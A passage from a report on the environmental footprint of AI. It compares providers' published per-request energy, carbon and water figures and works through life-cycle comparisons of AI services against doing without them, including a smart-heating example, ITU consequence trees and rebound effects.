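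Berget published its inputs, so readers can check its figures. The grid factors for Texas and Germany are nearly the same, at 333 g and 337 g per kilowatt-hour, yet the request emits 3.2 g in Texas and 2.5 g in Germany. The difference is presumably due to less efficient cooling in a hot climate, so the headline comparison with Sweden probably reflects cooling as well as the grid. Even with a PUE of 1.8, the highest that Berget mentions, 4 Wh gives 2.4 g from electricity, while 90% of 3.2 g is 2.9 g. Rounding may account for part of the gap.

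The Swedish result depends mostly on an assumed 1,000 kg of embodied carbon per GPU. This is well above the 463 to 679 kg in the server studies described earlier, although those cover older chips. Halving the assumed value would cut the result from 0.38 g to about 0.21 g per request. Berget counts the embodied carbon of refurbished hardware as zero, which would lower the result to 0.04 g. A competitor that assigned second-hand servers a share of their production emissions would report a much higher figure for the same equipment.

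### The figures side by side

| Provider | Functional unit | Published result | Boundary | Electricity factor | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, 2025 | 400-token answer | 1.14 g, 45 mL | Serving and hardware production | Location-based, value not given | Probably includes power stations |
| Google, May 2025 | Median text prompt, length not given | 0.24 Wh, 0.03 g, 0.26 mL | Serving, idle machines, overheads, hardware production | Market-based, 94 g/kWh | On site |
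| OpenAI, June 2025 | Average query, undefined | 0.34 Wh, 0.32 mL | Not given | No carbon figure | Not given, probably on site |
| Berget AI, October 2026 | 5,000 tokens in, 387 out | About 4 Wh; 0.38 g in Sweden, 3.2 g in Texas | Serving and hardware production | Location-based, 8 and 333 g/kWh | On site: none in Sweden, 6 mL in Texas |

None of the per-request figures includes training or users' devices, except possibly OpenAI's. The entry for Mistral's water is an inference. If all 45 mL were for on-site cooling at Google's rate, a 400-token answer would use about 39 Wh, which is implausibly high, so the figure probably includes other water use. Mistral also supports counting all significant upstream impacts.

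Some differences between published figures can be corrected. With the location-based emission factor, generating the electricity for Google's prompt emits 0.24 Wh × 0.345 g/Wh = 0.083 g of CO2e, or 0.093 g with the hardware included. Adding the water used by power stations, at 2.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, raises the prompt's water use from 0.26 to 0.81 mL.

| | As published | After correction |
|---|---|---|
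| Mistral's carbon ÷ Google's | About 35 | 12 |
| Mistral's water ÷ Google's | 173 | 56 |

(The first ratio uses Google's unrounded 0.033 g.)

The correction removes about two-thirds of each gap. The remaining factor of 12 doesn't show that Google's models are 12 times as efficient, because the two figures differ in other ways. Mistral's is for 400 tokens and one large model. Google gives no length, and its figure is for whichever model served the median prompt. Neither company reports the quality of the answers. Off-site water, the difference that Fernandez and colleagues pointed to, is far from fully explaining the gap in water, since a factor of 56 remains.

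OpenAI's figures can't be corrected, because it is unclear whether the 0.34 Wh includes cooling. The 0.34 Wh can still be multiplied by a grid factor, but applying PUE would count cooling twice if it is already included, and leaving PUE out would make the result too low if it isn't. The request in Berget's example has a known length, but its 5,000-token prompt is much longer than an ordinary question, so its 4 Wh can't fairly be compared with Google's 0.24 Wh.

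### Estimating undisclosed models

Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published a comparison of its own models' energy use. Customers who need such figures have to rely on outside estimates.

*EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) describes an open-source program that estimates the impacts of a request from the bottom up. The program adds the impacts of the electricity used for the request to a share of the impacts of producing the server, and reports carbon, metal depletion and primary energy. It leaves out training, networks, users' devices and end of life. Its main inputs are the number of output tokens, the model's total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Companies keep the size of closed models secret, so Rincé and Banse make "educated guesses" about it and about the hardware.

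The resulting ranges are wide. According to Elsworth and colleagues, EcoLogits gave 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for an answer of only 50 tokens, and even the lower end is five times Altman's average. EcoLogits may assume models that are too large, or servers that handle too few requests at once, but Altman's undefined figure is too weak a test to settle which. Other outside estimates for a ChatGPT prompt differ about tenfold. One from 2023 was around 3 Wh, while Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was 0.3 Wh, assuming newer chips and about 100 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's estimate is close to Altman's figure, but this is weak confirmation because Altman's figure is undefined.

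*Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) avoids the guesses about model size by applying EcoLogits only to open models. It estimates the energy each model used on 2,157 long tasks in fields such as law, finance and coding. Kimi K3 scored highest and used 1.7 MWh, or about 790 Wh per task. The runner-up, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 4% lower and used about 65 Wh per task. These estimates depend on assumed hardware and exclude the energy used to process input, which took between 8% and half of the GPU time in the earlier agent example. The energy ranking could therefore change if some models reread much more text than others.

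CLEER, which the advisory company Sustainable AI Group released on 29 September 2026, starts from measurements instead. The researchers ran more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 tests with different hardware and batch sizes. They matched each closed model to the open models whose observed performance was most similar, and used the measured power of those models to estimate a range for the closed one. This avoids guessing the number of parameters, but to the extent that the match relies on speed, a provider that runs a large model quickly on many GPUs could make it look like a small one.

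Estimated energy use for the same task varied by a factor of more than 30 between models. The most capable tiers, such as Claude Opus, used nearly four times as much energy as the light ones, such as Haiku. A typical agent session used 27 times as much as a typical chat. Price did not reliably indicate energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimate in about one in five comparisons.

These ratios are more reliable than the absolute figures, because many errors affect both models in a comparison. But Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes every model uses the same number of tokens, so it doesn't account for a model needing twice as many to finish a job. The dashboard's carbon figures also use pessimistic defaults, with electricity from gas generators at 640 g per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.45. With these defaults, the 0.22 Wh that Google's prompt uses before overheads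 produces 0.20 g from electricity, nine times Google's own result. Users can change both settings, so anyone quoting the dashboard should state the values they used.

Any method of this kind is difficult to validate. The researchers calibrated CLEER against the few figures that providers have disclosed, so agreement with those figures is no independent test. This applies most to Gemini, because its chips can't be measured from outside and its estimates are anchored to Google's published energy figure. A better test is to treat an open model as closed, estimate its energy from the other models, and compare the estimate with a measurement. Repeating this for every open model would give a typical error, and a difference between two closed models smaller than that error would mean little. Boris Gamazaychikov, who leads the group, told Heatmap that providers who think the estimates are wrong should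 prove it with data.

### A checklist for published figures

If the first or fourth question below has no answer, the figure may indicate an order of magnitude, but it can't support a ranking.

1. What did the user receive? Look for a task, a length and a level of quality, since "a query" could be almost anything.
2. Is the figure a mean, a median or a marginal value? Only a mean can be multiplied by the number of requests to give a total.
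3. Does the boundary include idle machines, cooling, hardware production and training, and how were the shared parts divided?
4. Did the provider publish the energy in watt-hours, so that others can apply a different grid factor?
5. Is the electricity factor location-based or market-based, and what are its value and year?
6. Does the water figure include power stations?
7. Which version of the model does the figure describe, and when did someone measure or estimate it?
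8. Who checked the work, and did they see the underlying data?

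## Comparing an AI service with doing without it

A building owner considering AI heating control may first want to know whether the building would do less environmental damage without it. For that comparison, the functional unit has to be the activity the AI serves, such as keeping the building at 20°C for a year. The system boundary then includes the boiler's fuel.

Ligozat and colleagues call the activity without AI *M*₁ and the same activity with AI *M*₂. The net effect is

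Δ(*M*₂|*M*₁) = LCA(*M*₂) − LCA(*M*₁)

LCA(*M*₂) includes the AI service itself. Each indicator has its own Δ, and a negative value means that the AI reduces that impact. Ligozat and colleagues prefer these separate values to an equation by Bommasani and colleagues that puts every benefit and cost in dollars, because a dollar total has the drawbacks of any single score. Comparing whole activities also captures side effects outside the computing, such as the added air resistance from the laser scanner on a self-driving car's roof.

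### A smart-heating example

Suppose an office building burns 100,000 kWh of gas a year, emitting 230 g of CO₂e per kWh. A model that predicts when rooms will be empty cuts gas use by 10%. It needs 50 sensors, which last ten years and each draw 2 watts from a grid that emits 400 g of CO₂e per kWh. These numbers are all invented. The comparison leaves out the boiler because it is the same with or without the model.

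| Per year | Carbon (kg CO₂e) | Minerals and metals (g antimony equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI:** gas | 23,000 | 1.0 |
| **With AI:** gas | 20,700 | 0.9 |
| Making and disposing of sensors | 75 | 3.0 |
| Electricity for sensors | 350 | 0.1 |
| Share of servers, including training | 25 | 0.1 |
| **Total with AI** | **21,150** | **4.1** |
| **Δ** | **−1,850** | **+3.1** |

The AI service emits 450 kg, about a fifth of the emissions it avoids by saving gas. It lowers carbon emissions overall as long as it saves more than 2% of the gas. Mineral depletion rises, and a better model can't reverse that, since eliminating gas use entirely would avoid only 1 g of depletion. Using 10 sensors instead of 50 would help more, shrinking the increase to about 0.6 g if the model could still save as much gas.

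Ligozat and colleagues cite one real study of this kind, by Bracquené, De Bock and Duflou (2020). It found that smart thermostats almost always save more energy than they need over their life cycle, but it left out the computing used to learn when people are at home.

### Choosing the reference situation

The case without AI is the reference situation. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), it should be the same activity over the same period. Comparing with last year's gas bill breaks this rule. If last winter was colder and the building burned 108,000 kWh of gas that winter, the bills would show a saving of 18,000 kWh, but the model caused only 10,000 kWh of it.

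The reference must also be what the owner would have done without the AI service. In the table's second row, the reference is a cheap timer that would already have saved 7% of the gas. In the third, it is a building with a heat pump that uses 33,000 kWh a year on a grid that emits 40 g per kWh.

| Without AI, the building would have | Saved on heating (kg CO₂e) | AI service (kg CO₂e) | Δ (kg CO₂e) |
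|---|---|---|---|
| A gas boiler with no timer | 2,300 | 450 | −1,850 |
| A gas boiler with a timer | 690 | 450 | −240 |
| A heat pump on low-carbon electricity | 132 | 135 | +3 |

The same model therefore saves nearly two tonnes or nothing, depending on the reference. A seller has a motive to pick the first row, so ITU and ETSI require the reference to be credible and up to date. A reference that describes the past must be based on observations of what that user did before adopting the AI. Assessors must also show that they did not cherry-pick the cases they observed.

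An assessment can easily overstate the emissions avoided when AI replaces people's work. *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025), by the European industry association AIOTI, includes an example of automated factory inspection. It estimates emissions from workers' travel, waste and physical exertion, basing the last on kilocalories burned per minute. An assessor who counts all of these as avoided assumes that the workers stop travelling and eating once inspection is automated. The assessment should count only emissions that actually change, such as those from heating a workshop that no longer needs it.

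Many uses of generative AI replace nothing. Suppose generating an AI image emits 5 g and commissioning an illustration emits 500 g. If every AI image replaced a commission, each would reduce emissions by 495 g. If only one in 200 does, the avoided commissions average 2.5 g per image, so each image adds a net 2.5 g on average. ITU and ETSI therefore ask assessors to specify whether an application replaces a digital service or generates new uses.

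### What studies of AI for the climate leave out

Ligozat and colleagues checked how often researchers make this comparison. They took papers cited in the 2019 survey *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, mostly from fields the survey marked as especially promising, and graded each on a six-step scale, from no mention of an environmental gain to a full comparison of LCAs. About half contained no environmental evaluation. Many others gave only a distant proxy, such as the program's running time. A few estimated the energy saved, but none counted the impacts of the AI service.

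Some of these papers aim only to improve a forecast or an algorithm, so the lack of an LCA is not always a fault. But without one, nobody can cite them as evidence of a net benefit.

Later reviews cover different questions but show little sign of improvement. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026) examined 61 works published between 2019 and 2025 on AI's own footprint and found that they still concentrate on operation. In *Beyond Counting Carbon* (2025), Cook, Jacob and colleagues reviewed methods for estimating net carbon effects. When they reworked a published case study to follow the principles that most frameworks share, the result changed greatly.

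Public claims about AI's climate benefits have weaker support. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign group, analysed 154 such claims by companies and institutions and found that 26% cited published academic research and 36% cited nothing. It found no verifiable, substantial cut in emissions resulting from consumer chatbots. CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* concludes that the other 74% of the claims are "unproven". That goes too far, since a claim without an academic citation may have other good evidence. The papers cited for the remaining claims may also ignore the AI's own footprint.

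Choosing only environmental applications also biases the overall assessment of AI. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) criticises researchers for looking for green uses of AI instead of asking how most existing applications affect the environment.

### Consequence trees and the ITU rules

The main rules for this comparison are in ITU's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025), known as Recommendation L.1480. It covers digital technology in general, and L.1801 and its European twin apply it to AI. The assessor compares two scenarios over the same period, one with the technology and one without, and adds up the first-, second- and higher-order effects. ("Higher-order" here covers what this report calls third-order effects.)

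To find the effects, the assessor draws a consequence tree, a diagram that starts from one use of the system and branches into everything that use changes. ITU and ETSI give the example of software developers who write code with AI. Their tree has 32 entries:

- 7 first-order effects, such as a share of the AI's life cycle and more powerful computers for the developers
- 12 second-order effects, such as fewer visits to online forums and changes in how fast the finished code runs
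- 9 higher-order effects, such as new products that the employer could not have built before
- 4 effects unrelated to carbon, such as a gradual loss of skill in coding without AI

The tree doesn't show quantities, and an indirect effect that looks minor can use more energy than the AI service itself. Suppose a developer's AI assistant uses 100 kWh a year, and the code runs on servers that use 1 million kWh a year. If the AI-written code takes 1% more energy to run, it adds 10,000 kWh a year, a hundred times the assistant's own use.

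AIOTI describes the three depths of assessment that L.1480 allows. All three cover second-order effects. A Tier 1 assessment also assesses higher-order effects, using numbers where they are robust and words otherwise. A Tier 2 assessment only has to identify higher-order effects. For Tier 3, identifying them is only recommended, and the assessment does not count as rigorous under L.1480. Jérôme Fournier and François Bélorgey of Orange, who helped draft the original 2022 text, say that only results from the deepest level may be used in external communication, and only after third-party review. Three of AIOTI's four published examples are Tier 3, so they illustrate the method but can't support a marketing claim.

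L.1480 gives guidance only for greenhouse gases, so a compliant study of the heating system could report the 1,850 kg saved without calculating the rise in mineral depletion. ITU and ETSI advise adding such effects to the tree but leave the assessor to work out how to measure them. Frontier Economics' *Measuring the real carbon footprint across ICT & transport* also says the method is clear about which effects to consider but vague about how to estimate them.

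ITU's newer Recommendation L.1520, *Enablement indicator of information and communication technologies to other sectors*, took effect in March 2026 and is less demanding than L.1480. According to CADE's *ITU adopts new standard on measuring ICT impact on climate goals*, L.1520 also compares a case with the technology to a hypothetical one without it, and adds indicators such as cost and reliability. It mentions rebound but is guidance, not a compliance tool. L.1480 remains the better basis for a claim about net emissions.

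### Rebound

A rebound effect occurs when people use a saving to consume more. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) distinguishes direct rebound, which is more of the same activity, from indirect rebound, which is more of something else. The saving can be time as well as money, and *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls rebound from saved time the "spare time rebound effect".

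Suppose the office workers find heating cheaper and turn it up, using 3,000 of the 10,000 kWh saved. This direct rebound of 30% reduces the net carbon saving from 1,850 to 1,160 kg. If gas costs €0.10 per kilowatt-hour and the AI service €300 a year, the owner still saves €400. Spending that on flights at 2 kg of CO₂e per euro would emit 800 kg and leave a saving of 360 kg, while spending it on average goods at 0.3 kg per euro would emit 120 kg.

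The functional unit can hide direct rebound. If the unit is a building heated to 20°C and the workers now choose 21°C, scaling the result back to 20°C removes the extra gas from the comparison. Reporting the building's total emissions next to the figure per functional unit solves this.

Rebound above 100% means that greater efficiency raises total consumption. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed this with coal and steam engines in the 19th century. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) describes rebound as particularly critical for AI because AI's efficiency is improving quickly. It also lists obsolescence, where AI shortens the useful life of something else, as when people replace working phones to get AI features.

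The size of these effects is largely unknown. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) found no robust estimates of the economic rebound from AI's efficiency gains. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on business incentives, policy and social norms. A rebound rate measured in one market may therefore not apply in another.

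### When the deployment is large

Installing the system in one building doesn't change the price of gas or the number of chips that factories make, so average data are good enough for the assessment. If a government pays for the same system in a million buildings, gas use could fall by 10 TWh a year and factories would have to make 50 million sensors, so the assessor needs a consequential LCA.

The assessor starts from the decision and works out who would respond to it. Extra electricity comes at first from existing power stations and later from new ones. But if chip factories are already full, a programme that buys more chips takes them from other buyers, and production rises only when someone builds another factory. When the buildings use less gas, its price falls, so other users burn part of what was saved.

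Nobody knows these responses exactly, so the assessor calculates several scenarios. The table gives two for the heating programme.

| kg CO₂e per building per year | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Gas saved by the model | −2,300 | −2,300 |
| Direct rebound (10% or 30%) | +230 | +690 |
| Gas burned elsewhere (10% or 30% of the rest) | +207 | +483 |
| Electricity for sensors (50 or 500 g per kWh) | +44 | +438 |
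| Making sensors, and servers | +100 | +100 |
| Spending the money saved (nothing left, or €400 on average goods) | 0 | +120 |
| **Net effect** | **−1,719** | **−469** |

The programme lowers emissions in both scenarios, but the reduction is almost four times as large in one as in the other. If the owners in the strong scenario spent all €400 on flights, emissions would instead rise by 211 kg. The government therefore has more to gain from learning how owners spend the money than from measuring the servers more precisely.

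The comparison also depends on when emissions and savings occur. *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) warns of a "carbon debt", because AI's emissions are growing today while the savings take time. Even if later savings offset these emissions, the extra warming persists. A ten-year average hides this, so a large programme should report its emissions year by year.

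Across the whole economy, AI's effect on growth can add more emissions than computing does. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. In their scenario with weak climate policy and a modest boost to growth from AI, AI raises emissions in 2100 from 61.8 to 76.2 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year. Computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes and economic growth 12.8 billion, which implies that AI's useful applications save about 8.3 billion. Without the growth effect, the increase would be 1.6 billion tonnes instead of 14.4 billion.

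These scenarios do not share a functional unit, because the scenario with AI also produces more goods and services. AI causes the extra emissions in the model, but they do not measure how emissions would change if AI were used to produce the same goods and services.

Critics of consequential LCA object that its scenarios are speculative, and this model supports their objection. If AI boosts growth as much as an industrial revolution did, the increase in 2100 is 49.3 billion tonnes, more than three times as large. An assessor with an interest in the result could choose whichever scenario suits. But leaving an effect out also assumes a value for it, zero, which for rebound is rarely the most plausible one. This is a good reason to include uncertain effects as a range, though not to combine them with metered electricity in a single figure.

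A randomised trial can replace some of the speculation with evidence. The government could install the heating system in a randomly chosen half of the buildings first and compare metered gas use in the two halves over the same winter. The difference would include direct rebound, and the weather would affect both groups alike. The government would still need scenarios for gas prices and the owners' other spending, which it could revise as it monitored the programme.
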